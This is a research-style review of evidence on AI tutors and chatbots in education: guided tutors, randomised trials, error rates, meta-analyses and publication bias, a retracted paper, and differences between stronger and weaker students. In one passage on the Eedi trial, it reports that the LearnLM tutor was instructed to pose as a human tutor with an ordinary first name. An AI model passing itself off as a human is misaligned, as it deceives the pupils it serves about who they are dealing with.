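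Two of the larger trials with students did not find that AI made their work more alike. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes compared student essays written with and without access to AI. A detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the text in the AI group as machine-written, but that group's essays were no more alike than the other group's. At Bocconi, the ideas of students who had ChatGPT differed from their classmates' about as much as the ideas of students who had neither ChatGPT nor the trial's lesson.

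The studies probably disagree partly because students took different amounts of text from the chatbot. By the third session of the MIT study, ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting. At Middlebury, fewer than a third of the students with access asked for a draft, so most of the writing was still their own.

How much AI makes people's writing alike also depends on the task. A story about one's own life can go in any direction, so a repeated character such as Sally stands out. The Middlebury students had all read the same introduction to their topic and then answered a narrow question, such as which of three barriers to carbon capture matters most. Their essays would have had much in common even without AI, so AI had less room to make them more alike. The studies also measured different things, from the wording of whole essays to the main idea in a short recommendation.

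Even where AI makes students' work more alike, their thinking isn't necessarily worse. Thirty students who each reason carefully about the same evidence may well reach the same conclusion. Schools also encourage sameness in other ways. The Bocconi graders gave lower marks to answers that were further from the usual ones, so students there had a reason to be conventional whether or not they used ChatGPT.

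There is also little sign that students keep writing like a chatbot after they stop using it. In the MIT study, former ChatGPT users repeated phrases from their earlier sessions when they wrote without it, but they were writing about the same topics again and may have remembered the phrases. When the Middlebury students answered a new question on their topic without AI a week later, the detector no longer found a difference between the two groups.

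## Do tutors that guide instead of answering avoid the harm?

Tutors that guide instead of answering mostly avoid the harm, if students use them. Students with such a tutor did not learn less than similar students without AI in any of the trials below. But the largest gains usually come from trials that compared the tutor with something very different, such as ordinary lessons in schools short of qualified teachers. When pupils did the same practice with and without a tutor, the tutor added little, and many pupils ignored it when using it was optional.

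### How a guided tutor works

Suppose a pupil is asked for the value of x² − 3x when x is −2, and she answers −2. A general-purpose chatbot might reply that x² is 4 and 3x is −6, so the answer is 4 − (−6) = 10. A guided tutor might ask, "What did you get for 3x?" If she says −6, it could ask her to write out the whole subtraction using that number. She writes 4 − (−6), sees that she had taken away 6 instead of −6, and gets 10 herself.

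Both replies can come from the same language model with different instructions. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested a tutor on Eedi, a British maths platform, and published its instructions in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The tutor ran on LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching. They instructed it to ask one question at a time, deal with the pupil's particular mistake, and let pupils leave when they wanted to. The last line of the instructions was "Do not give the student the answer."

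A model can follow such instructions more reliably if it is given the answer. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option matches a common mistake. When a pupil chose one, the platform sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's choice, the correct solution and an explanation of what the pupil had probably misunderstood. Teachers supplied similar material for the guided tutor in the Turkish trial. Such material is much easier to prepare in maths than in subjects without a single right answer, and Google and Eedi say their results offer limited evidence about history or literature.

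Some tutors also break their help into steps. NUMI, a maths platform for American middle schools, has a button marked "Help me get started", which offers two possible first steps, one based on a plausible mistake. The pupil chooses one, finds out whether it was right, and does the rest herself. After her first wrong answer, NUMI takes her through the solution one step at a time. FutureEd, an American education think tank, points out that a pupil can easily skim an ordinary worked solution and move on without finding out what she did wrong.

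Other designs try to make students do some work before they get help. Physics lecturers at Harvard told their AI tutor to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to the public broadcaster KQED. They also gave it the feedback notes they had prepared for their own classes. A stricter design keeps the AI locked until the student has spent some time working alone.

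### How often the tutor is wrong

Eedi had seventeen experienced teachers read every message LearnLM drafted and change it if needed before the pupil saw it. They sent 74% of the 3,617 drafts unaltered. In the rest, they found no harmful content and only five factual errors, about one for every 700 of all drafts. In one error, LearnLM asked about three numbers when there were two, and in another it wrote "triangle" in Chinese characters.

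The true number of errors could be higher, because the teachers looked for errors only among the messages they had changed, and so didn't count any they missed the first time. About a third of their changes were meant to make a message clearer or more accurate in context, so a draft without an outright error could still confuse a pupil. The error rate was still very low, but the tutor had been given the correct solution, so the rate doesn't show how often it would make mistakes on a problem a pupil typed in from her own worksheet.

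### Gains in physics, maths and English

The most striking gain comes from a Harvard study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared their physics tutor with classes in which students solve problems together and get feedback from the lecturer. They split 194 students into two groups, and each group had one lesson with the tutor and one in class. An earlier draft of the paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

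This is a demanding comparison because the classes were already well designed and covered the same material. But the result comes from two lessons at a highly selective university, and students took the test immediately afterwards. The people who built the tutor also taught the course. Kestin told KQED that he doesn't think AI should replace professors or in-person teaching.

Google and Eedi tested LearnLM for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a short written hint, and 74 to chat with a tutor, whenever they got the first question in a unit wrong. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human working alone or LearnLM with a human checking its messages.

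Pupils then tried the same question again. They got it right 93% of the time after LearnLM, 91% after a human tutor and 65% after a hint. This is a weak test of learning, since the tutored pupils had just discussed that question. The first question of the next unit, on a new topic, is a better test. Pupils answered it correctly 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint.

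The lead over human tutors could be due to chance, as the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 12. The lead over hints is clearer, but pupils who cancelled a tutoring session got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them among the pupils with hints. If less motivated pupils cancelled more often, this would make tutoring look better than it was.

LearnLM might also have done worse without supervision. Of the teachers' changes, 44% were to the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer. One teacher recalled that "quite often the students just got frustrated". Pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was instructed to pose as a human tutor with an ordinary first name. Pupils may have been more patient with a tutor they thought was a person.

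*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 maths classes in 12 schools either to carry on as usual or to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils in the Gemini classes used Guided Learning, a setting in which Gemini asks questions and explains instead of just answering. Their teachers introduced the topic, had them work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion.

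Over eight weeks, classes with Gemini gained 0.26 SD more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google and Fab AI also describe the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is so large because pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a whole year.

Pupils rarely tried to get Gemini to do the work. Conversations mainly about getting answers made up only 5% of messages, whereas the Turkish pupils with a plain chatbot mostly asked for answers. But the Gemini classes also differed in other ways. Their teachers had to set clear goals and write questions for each lesson, and pupils worked in pairs on tablets or computers. All the teachers received the same training, but those in the other classes didn't have to use it. Better-planned lessons or work in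 pairs may therefore explain some of the gain.

Teachers also played a large part in the World Bank's trial in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues, 2025). According to Contractor and Reyes, pupils used Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, in teacher-guided after-school English sessions. The overall gain was 0.31 SD. The guidance came from the teacher and the prepared prompts, so the result suggests that an ordinary chatbot can be useful in a well-run lesson. It doesn't show how much Copilot contributed, because the pupils also got extra teaching.

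### The same practice with and without AI

The best way to isolate a tutor's effect is to give two groups the same exercises but only one of them the tutor. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, did this with more than 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026, the pupils spent one lesson on NUMI, watching short videos and solving problems. The researchers randomly gave half of them the AI tutor, and the others saw a worked solution after each mistake. Independently of this, they required half of the pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

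The three-in-a-row rule was meant to give pupils a reason to use the tutor properly. Pupils who must get the next three problems right after a mistake have more need to understand it than pupils who can just move on. About a week later, all the pupils took a test without AI, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that other pupils had practised.

Among pupils who had to follow the rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after a mistake, though they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. On the later test, 40.2% of them correctly answered the question matching the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutor had helped them learn.

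Walker and colleagues call this gain significant, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. In their plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), they also put a different comparison first, between each pupil's results on practised and unpractised topics. On that measure, they could not tell whether the tutor and the rule together helped. Without the rule, the tutor made almost no difference.

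Still, three percentage points isn't negligible for one lesson. Practising the first exercise without AI or the rule raised scores on the matching question by only about four points. Without the tutor, the rule made pupils 29 percentage points more likely to get three answers in a row right, but they did no better a week later. Schools that rely on such platforms to track what each pupil has learned could therefore be misled.

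The same school district also took part in a much longer trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's guided tutor, for two years in 18 middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In randomly chosen year groups, they spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. The other year groups had their usual sessions, which in most of the schools included other maths software.

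The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in its second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that an hour of practice in the programme produced about as much learning as an hour on Khan Academy without AI. The tutor may therefore have added nothing to what students learned from the practice.

One reason is that pupils did not use Khanmigo much. Almost all tried it at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested question. Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils used Khanmigo.

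NUMI partly avoided this problem by stepping in after a mistake without waiting for the pupil to ask. That may be why its pupils used the tutor more, but novelty may also have played a part, since they had it for only one lesson.

### Are hints better than answers?

The Turkish trial suggested that guided tutors avoid the harm, since pupils who used one did better in the exam than those with the plain chatbot. Several later experiments found no such advantage, and in two of them students did better with freer access to help.

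In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected students to learn more if they had to read before asking an AI for help. They gave 334 students in a Berlin laboratory 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also ask an AI tutor questions throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes. The tutor looked up relevant passages in the course material before it replied. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

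Students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on average than those with only the text. The advantage was 0.34 SD for students who could use the tutor from the start and 0.13 SD for those who had to wait, though the smaller advantage could be due to chance. The difference between these two groups narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The students who waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others gradually used it more as they read. Fischer and colleagues think the burst interrupted their studying. A simpler possible explanation is that they had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25.

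Other studies of delayed help have had mixed results. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Rotter and colleagues (2026) with university students in Spain, in which a program decided whether and when each student could use AI. These students scored higher on a reading test than students with unlimited access, but not clearly higher than students without AI. Rai and colleagues (2026) and Singh and colleagues (2026) studied American students. In one study, students had to attempt a task before they could use AI. In the other, they received help automatically when they seemed to be struggling. Neither change clearly improved learning.

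The most direct challenge to using hints comes from an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026), which is also in the Stanford review. GPT-5 gave feedback to 199 American college students. Some immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints first and the answer later. Students who got the answer immediately did better on the test that followed, but those who got hints first felt more encouraged and independent, and reported working harder.

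Bassner and colleagues also tested a guided tutor in their trial with programming students in Munich, and found that it increased students' knowledge no more than ChatGPT did. Students with ChatGPT had learned no more than those without AI, so neither tool seems to have helped them learn more.

These results fit the Turkish one if withholding answers helps mainly when students would otherwise use them to skip the practice. The Turkish pupils could ask for the solution before trying anything. The students in Cao's experiment were getting feedback on their own work, and those in Berlin had a text to understand, so neither group had solutions to copy. For a beginner who has already tried a problem, a clear explanation may be more useful than another hint. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the task and when students get the answer.

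The problems a tutor sets may matter as much as how it gives help. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. For some students, the software chose each problem based on how they had been working, while the others followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a final test without AI. This result is more impressive than its size suggests, because both groups had a tutor and the course lasted for months.

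### Can students learn to use an ordinary chatbot this way?

A school could leave the chatbot as it is and try to change how pupils use it. This would be cheaper than building a tutor, and pupils could keep the same habits at home. The evidence so far is mixed.

Short written advice made no clear difference in the Esperanto experiment at Nottingham. Walker and colleagues report that Fütterer and colleagues (2026) tested adding guidance to a chatbot's replies, with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 studying physics or English. Some pupils got reminders of why the topic was useful, and others got suggestions for how to study. Neither group learned more than pupils with standard ChatGPT, and the study suggestions made the material seem less relevant to the pupils who got them.

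Anand and Idan (2026) had slightly more success with American undergraduates, mostly engineering students, who spent three days studying how machine learning works. They gave some beginners a map of the main concepts and an order for studying them with ChatGPT. These students did somewhat better than beginners who used ChatGPT without a plan. Beginners often don't know what to ask, and unlike general advice, a list of concepts solves that problem.

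Another approach is to require students to produce something of their own. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) tried this in secondary schools and found that pupils who took notes while using a chatbot later understood and remembered a text better than pupils who only used the chatbot. But pupils could ask the chatbot to write the notes, so the method depends on someone making sure they don't.

### What the tutor is compared with

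A tutor can look very effective or almost useless depending on what the pupils in the comparison group were doing. The table gives most of the results above in standard deviations. The figures for LearnLM and NUMI are rough because they come from the share of pupils who answered a single question correctly.

| Tutor | Compared with | Gain without AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot after school, Nigeria | No access to the programme | 0.31 |
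| Gemini in half of maths lessons, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 |
| LearnLM with human checking, UK | A written hint | 0.20 |
| LearnLM with human checking, UK | A human tutor | 0.11 (could be zero) |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual extra sessions, often with other software | 0.06–0.08 |
| NUMI with the three-in-a-row rule, Tennessee | The same platform with worked solutions | 0.06 (could be zero) |

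The gains are generally smaller when what students would otherwise use is better, though the Harvard result doesn't fit this pattern. The trials also differ in length, country and age group, so the alternative can't be the whole explanation. Still, a school that already uses good practice software should probably expect gains closer to the bottom of the table than the top, while a school with too few qualified teachers could reasonably hope for more.

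Most of these trials were also short. At Harvard and in Berlin, students took the test straight after studying, and Eedi's pupils answered the next question on the same day. A small advantage after one lesson might grow if pupils used the tutor every week, or disappear once it was no longer new. The Khanmigo trial is the only one in the table that lasted more than a school term, and its pupils soon said little to the tutor.

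Developers helped run many of these trials. Google took part in the tests of LearnLM and Gemini, the Harvard lecturers tested their own tutor, and the NUMI researchers had their platform built for the study. A co-founder of the company behind the Berlin tutor collaborated on that experiment. This doesn't make the results wrong. In Sierra Leone, an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. But developers know how to get the best from their own product, and they can give a trial more support than a school would normally receive. Google and Fab AI had a monitor at each of the 12 schools to charge the devices and fix technical problems.

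More independent evidence is coming. The American non-profit Accelerate has commissioned evaluations of AI tools already used in schools, which it describes in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). The evaluations cover about 21,000 students in 14 states, and Accelerate has promised to publish disappointing results as well as encouraging ones. The studies compare users with similar non-users instead of assigning the tools at random, so they will be weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

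### When an ordinary chatbot is one click away

In these trials, pupils usually had no easier option than the guiding tutor. Google and Fab AI set up the accounts in Sierra Leone so that pupils couldn't leave Guided Learning. In the Berlin laboratory, students couldn't open any other website, though two managed to keep the tutor or the text open during the test. The pupils in Tennessee and the UK were in class, often with a teacher in the room.

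A guided tutor takes longer by design, which gives a pupil who wants to finish her homework a reason to avoid it, and at home she can open ChatGPT instead. On NUMI, pupils took almost three minutes longer to correct each mistake with the tutor than with a worked solution. A pupil who makes five mistakes in an evening would therefore spend about 15 minutes more, while a general-purpose chatbot could finish the whole worksheet in seconds.

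Pupils may not use the time that schools set aside for AI tutoring. LA School Report, an education news site, describes a study of an AI tutoring programme in two American school districts. Pupils were expected to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

A guided tutor can therefore protect pupils during a lesson while they keep copying answers at home. None of these trials gave pupils a guided tutor for their homework and then measured how often they used an ordinary chatbot instead.

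## Why do many research summaries report large gains?

Many summaries average results that don't all measure learning, and studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, pooled 228 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between AI and gains in cognition. That converts to about 1.25 standard deviations (SD), three times the typical effect of a human tutor. By comparison, pupils gained about 0.3 SD in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where AI tutoring did well.

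### Averaging different things

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Researchers search for every study on a question, convert each result into standard deviations, and give more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the larger ones. This can be useful because trials that are each too small to detect an effect may detect it together.

But converting results to the same scale doesn't make them measure the same thing. Suppose that in two studies, students who write essays with ChatGPT get marks 0.9 and 0.8 SD higher than students who write alone. In a third, students who have studied with ChatGPT for a month take an exam without it and score 0.2 SD lower than their classmates. With equal weights, the average is:

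(0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.5

Two of the three studies measured assisted performance, and the only one that measured unaided performance found a loss, so it is wrong to call the 0.5 SD gain a learning gain.

Something similar happened with real studies of programming. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies and found an average gain in exam scores of 0.14 SD, which could be due to chance. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam. When the researchers separated the two kinds of exam, the effect was 0.76 SD where students could use AI and −0.06 SD where they couldn't, so the overall average doesn't describe either kind well.

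*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) checked the studies behind two prominent meta-analyses of ChatGPT, by Deng and colleagues (2025) and Wang and Fan (2025). Deng and colleagues' studies included 48 comparisons that tested students' performance directly, and in seven of these the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. The same was true of eight of the 36 comparisons in Wang and Fan's. In one study, students with ChatGPT used it to translate the test passage, while the others translated by hand.

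### A popular paper and its retraction

In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, published in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan concluded that ChatGPT improved students' learning performance by 0.87 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile. They also reported gains of about 0.46 SD in both higher-order thinking and students' perceptions of their learning, and recommended using ChatGPT widely across grade levels.

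Ben Williamson, a digital education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, said in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month. Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

Six days after Wang and Fan published their paper, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalysed its data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* and found that the evidence for a benefit disappeared once they allowed for missing studies. A critique by another group, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, described errors in how Wang and Fan had copied data from the original studies. It reported that two weeks of correspondence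 with them had not resolved the problems, and urged the editors to consider a retraction.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. The editor cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, and added that Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. The notice doesn't specify the discrepancies. Lawson and colleagues separately found some obvious problems with the 51 studies, which included one paper twice, a retracted paper, a study without a comparison group and another meta-analysis.

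Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis is still in print and reports a similar gain of 0.70 SD, but it does not independently support Wang and Fan's result, because 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles were also in Deng and colleagues' review. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill (2026) examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them.

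### The studies nobody published

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results get published and studies with disappointing ones don't. It distorts averages most when the studies are small. In a trial with 30 students in each group, a difference has to be about half a standard deviation (SD) to be statistically significant. Suppose a tool really raises scores by 0.2 SD and 20 teams each run a trial of this size. About two of them will find a gain of 0.5 SD or more by luck. If only those two publish, a meta-analysis will report an effect more than twice the real one.

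Statisticians can look for signs of unpublished studies. If small studies report much larger effects than big ones, or if many results are only just statistically significant, some disappointing results are probably missing. Researchers can then estimate the average effect with those results included. These corrections are uncertain, because small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons. For example, it is easier to supervise 30 students closely than 3,000.

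The largest analysis of this kind, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* by Bartoš and colleagues (2026), covers 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. The researchers found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After they corrected for it, the average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure. An effect of that size would move an average student to about the 58th percentile. The corrected average is very close to the 0.19 SD average of the 14 randomised experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, but it is uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to 0.32 SD.

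Results also vary widely around that average. Bartoš and colleagues give a prediction interval of −1.5 to 1.9 SD, the range in which the true effect in another similar study would probably fall. An effect at the bottom of that range would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 6th percentile, and an effect at the top would move her to the 97th. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten are negative.

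A school therefore can't expect a gain of 0.2 SD just because that is the average. It also can't easily narrow the range, since Bartoš and colleagues looked for types of study with consistent benefits and found none. Much of the spread probably comes from pooling different tests, tools and comparison groups, so it doesn't follow that a particular tutor has a four-in-ten chance of harming its pupils. The school would learn far more from a trial of the same tool with similar pupils, ending in a test without AI. In a passage quoted in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Bartoš and colleagues say it is plausible that AI helps students learn, but that the evidence is too weak to support recommendations for schools.

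### A more careful summary with a large gain

Some large averages come from careful work. Strohmaier and colleagues update their meta-analysis of generative AI in maths every two months and correct it when they find mistakes. In the November 2026 version, they removed a study that had reported another team's data without acknowledgement. The remaining 37 studies, with 6,061 participants, show an average gain of 0.52 SD, and the researchers found no evidence of publication bias.

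This is the strongest evidence for a large benefit, at least in maths. The gain was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented ordinary teaching, but only 0.09 SD where it replaced the teacher. That fits the results from Sierra Leone, where teachers planned and led the lessons.

There are still reasons to expect less than 0.52 SD. The 12 studies that randomly assigned individual students averaged 0.35 SD, and only three of the 37 studies tested students again later. Strohmaier and colleagues' listed inclusion criteria require a measure of maths performance, but don't require students to take the test without AI. In another meta-analysis, which covered science, technology and engineering as well as maths, Boolzen and colleagues (2026) found an average of only 0.08 SD after correcting for publication bias.

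### What was the other group doing?

An average can also mislead when the original studies made unfair comparisons. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for interpreting a study's result: the researchers must describe exactly what students did with ChatGPT, describe what the comparison group did instead, and use a valid measure of learning. Of the experiments they checked from Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, only a small minority met all three. They concluded that nobody could yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, and that the average might be too high or too low.

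Lawson, Weidlich and colleagues then checked whether the two groups in each study in that meta-analysis had similar teaching methods, equal practice for the test and equal time. Only six of the 63 comparisons clearly met all three standards. Most of the others failed because the articles left out details, and 43 would have passed if those details were all satisfactory. But in 18 of the 19 comparisons where the teaching methods clearly differed, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. In a typical case, students with ChatGPT got feedback or help with problems, while the others got none.

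A school might reasonably reply that this is the comparison it cares about. If a teacher has no time to comment on 30 drafts, the choice may be between feedback from ChatGPT and no feedback at all. Such a study can show that the whole package helps, but not that ChatGPT was necessary.

### Keeping only the strongest studies

In their Stanford review, Walker and colleagues exclude weak studies using a standard from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US education department's service for judging education research. They first had an AI model rate experiments on eight points, such as whether the groups were alike at the start and whether anything besides the AI tool differed between them. They excluded any paper that got the lowest rating on any point, which left 81 of 185. Researchers then read those and 16 others and accepted 32, bringing the review's total to 52. The review describes these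 studies one by one instead of averaging their results.

Of the 32 new papers, 28 are about tools for students, and only five of those come from American schools. The five are the NUMI trial, the study of ALEKS records, a test of an interactive textbook with 58 high school students, and two studies of Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool for sixth-graders. Coursemojo users scored higher on state tests in both studies, but not on a second reading test in one of them. Neither study assigned the tool at random. American schools therefore have very few strong studies to guide them, and even fewer on any one subject or age group.

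The review also has limits. Most of the papers are preprints, which other experts have not yet formally reviewed for a journal. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed journal articles and the AI model may have rejected good studies before anyone read them. Their standard allows very small trials, and three of the new student studies had fewer than 25 participants.

### The same weaknesses in studies that find harm

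Studies that find harm can be just as small, short and dated. In a 2024 experiment by Stadler and colleagues, 91 German university students spent 20 minutes researching a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google, and those with ChatGPT gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. This is one of the six comparisons that met all of Lawson and colleagues' standards, so it was fairer than most. But it was a single session with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Kreijkes and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 in their note-taking trial.

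The meta-analyses don't settle whether newer models do less harm. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023, and Strohmaier and colleagues found no clear link between the model's age and the size of the gain.

Unequal study time can also make AI look harmful. In a 2025 trial by Barcaui, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation on AI, some with ChatGPT and some with traditional resources. The ChatGPT users scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But they reported spending 3.2 hours on the presentation, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so the result doesn't show that an hour with ChatGPT teaches less than an hour without it. It may still reflect ordinary coursework, where saving time is one of the main reasons to use a chatbot.

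## Which students gain and which lose?

Studies have not yet found a consistent pattern. In the Chinese county, high achievers lost more marks than other pupils after taking up chatbots. In Germany and Sierra Leone, students who started out ahead gained more from AI, while in Taiwan an AI tutor that chose each student's problems helped beginners most. Poorer American teenagers rely more on chatbots for schoolwork than richer ones do, but across OECD countries the most frequent users tend to come from better-off families. Walker and colleagues say in their Stanford review that the latest studies offer "little new evidence" on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality.

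### How everyone can gain while the gap grows

AI can widen gaps between students when some have better tools or more help using them. A school can fix unequal access by giving every pupil the same tutor, but gaps can still widen if some pupils get more out of it than others.

The invented exam marks below show the difference.

| Situation | Stronger pupil | Weaker pupil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
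| Neither has AI | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Only the stronger pupil has a guided tutor | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Both have the guided tutor | 80 | 54 | 26 |
| Both copy their homework from a chatbot | 56 | 40 | 16 |

Giving the weaker pupil the tutor as well raises her mark and narrows the gap from 30 to 26. Both pupils now have higher marks than they did without AI, but the gap is still wider than the original 20. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the marks are for. If the two are competing for one university place, the weaker pupil's chances are worse than they were without AI, but if she needs 52 to pass, the tutor has raised her mark enough.

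The gap is smallest in the last row because each pupil has lost a fifth of their marks. That is not progress, so a change in the gap means little unless we also know how the pupils' marks changed.

### Strong and weak students

The Chinese results closely resemble the last row. Strömberg and colleagues divided pupils into thirds by their exam marks in September 2022, before chatbots spread. Six to ten months after taking up AI, the top third had lost 24% in the monthly exams and the bottom third 16%. In the entrance exams, the losses were 18% and 11%.

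These percentages are shares of the average mark among pupils without AI, not of each group's own marks. If that average is set at 100 and marks follow a bell curve with the spread that the researchers' figures imply, the top third would start at about 116 and the bottom third at about 84. A loss of 24 points would then be 21% of the top third's own marks, and a loss of 16 would be 19% of the bottom third's. On this rough calculation, both groups lost about a fifth of their marks, and the high achievers lost more points mainly because they started with higher marks.

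High achievers also took up AI two to three months earlier than low achievers, when losses were somewhat larger. But losses shrank so slowly that the earlier start explains less than one point of the eight-point gap between the groups. The comparison also covers fewer pupils than the main results, because only about 8,500 of the 26,811 pupils had marks going back to September 2022.

Lehmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their two experiments with students learning Python. They pooled the 176 students and split them in half by their scores on a test taken beforehand. Access to ChatGPT raised the final score of the better-prepared half by about two and a half questions out of 20 and did nothing for the other half. "Better prepared" is relative, since students in the second experiment averaged only about three right answers on the first test.

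In a study by Lehmann and colleagues, less-prepared students with ChatGPT scored almost exactly the same on the final test as similar students without it. Better-prepared students gained from ChatGPT, so the gap between the two groups grew. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that AI harms students with less prior knowledge. Less-prepared students with ChatGPT did worse, by about one question, only when the researchers compared students who had got through the same number of exercises. That comparison leaves out part of ChatGPT's effect, because ChatGPT helped students get through more exercises.

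Results from other trials are just as mixed. Walker and colleagues report that pupils in Sierra Leone who were already better at maths gained more from lessons with Gemini. In the Taiwanese programming course, where everyone had the same AI tutor, choosing problems to suit each student helped beginners and students at lower-ranked schools most. For the American undergraduates who studied machine learning with ChatGPT, neither grades nor prior knowledge affected how much they gained.

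In a small trial by Chen and colleagues (2026) with 24 Canadian programming students, beginners who used ChatGPT did better on the coding task than beginners without it, but didn't understand the material any better. A teacher who saw only the code would have thought they were catching up.

### Why the results conflict

Strong students may both gain and lose the most from AI. A student who knows roughly how a loop works can ask why hers never stops, and can tell whether the reply makes sense. A beginner may not know what to ask. That would explain why better-prepared students gained more in the German experiments. But a student who usually learns a lot from her homework misses more when she copies it, which would explain the larger losses among top students in China. If this is right, the same strong students could pull ahead when they use AI in a well-run lesson and fall back towards the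 others when they use it at home. No trial has tested both settings with the same students.

The difficulty of the test also affects which pupils seem to gain or lose most. Suppose a tutor teaches every pupil enough to answer ten more questions. On a test where strong pupils already get 95 out of 100, they can gain only five marks, so the tutor will seem to help weak pupils more. This is called a ceiling effect. A hard test can hide losses in a similar way, because a pupil who would have scored 10 can't lose 20. A ceiling can't have hidden gains on the German test, where even the students with ChatGPT averaged only about nine out of 20 in the second experiment.

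Several workplace studies have found that AI helps the least skilled workers most, but they measured how well people worked while using AI, so they don't show that it would narrow gaps in what students learn. If a chatbot writes everyone's report, the reports will be about equally good whoever hands them in, and the same would be true of homework marks.

Many of these differences could also be due to chance, because comparing two effects takes far more students than measuring one. In a trial with 176 students, half of them with AI, an average effect of about 0.3 SD is large enough to be statistically significant, but a difference between the effects on the stronger and weaker halves has to be about 0.6 SD. In the German experiments, the true difference could be anywhere from a quarter of a question to almost five questions.

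Researchers can also split their students in many ways, such as by sex, age or wealth. If they test five separate splits, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant even if AI affects everyone equally. Lehmann and colleagues present their split as exploratory, which is a reason to treat it as a suggestion for the next experiment. The Chinese study is much larger, so its result is less likely to be due to chance, but it has the problems with recalled starting dates described earlier.

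### Boys, younger pupils and technology enthusiasts

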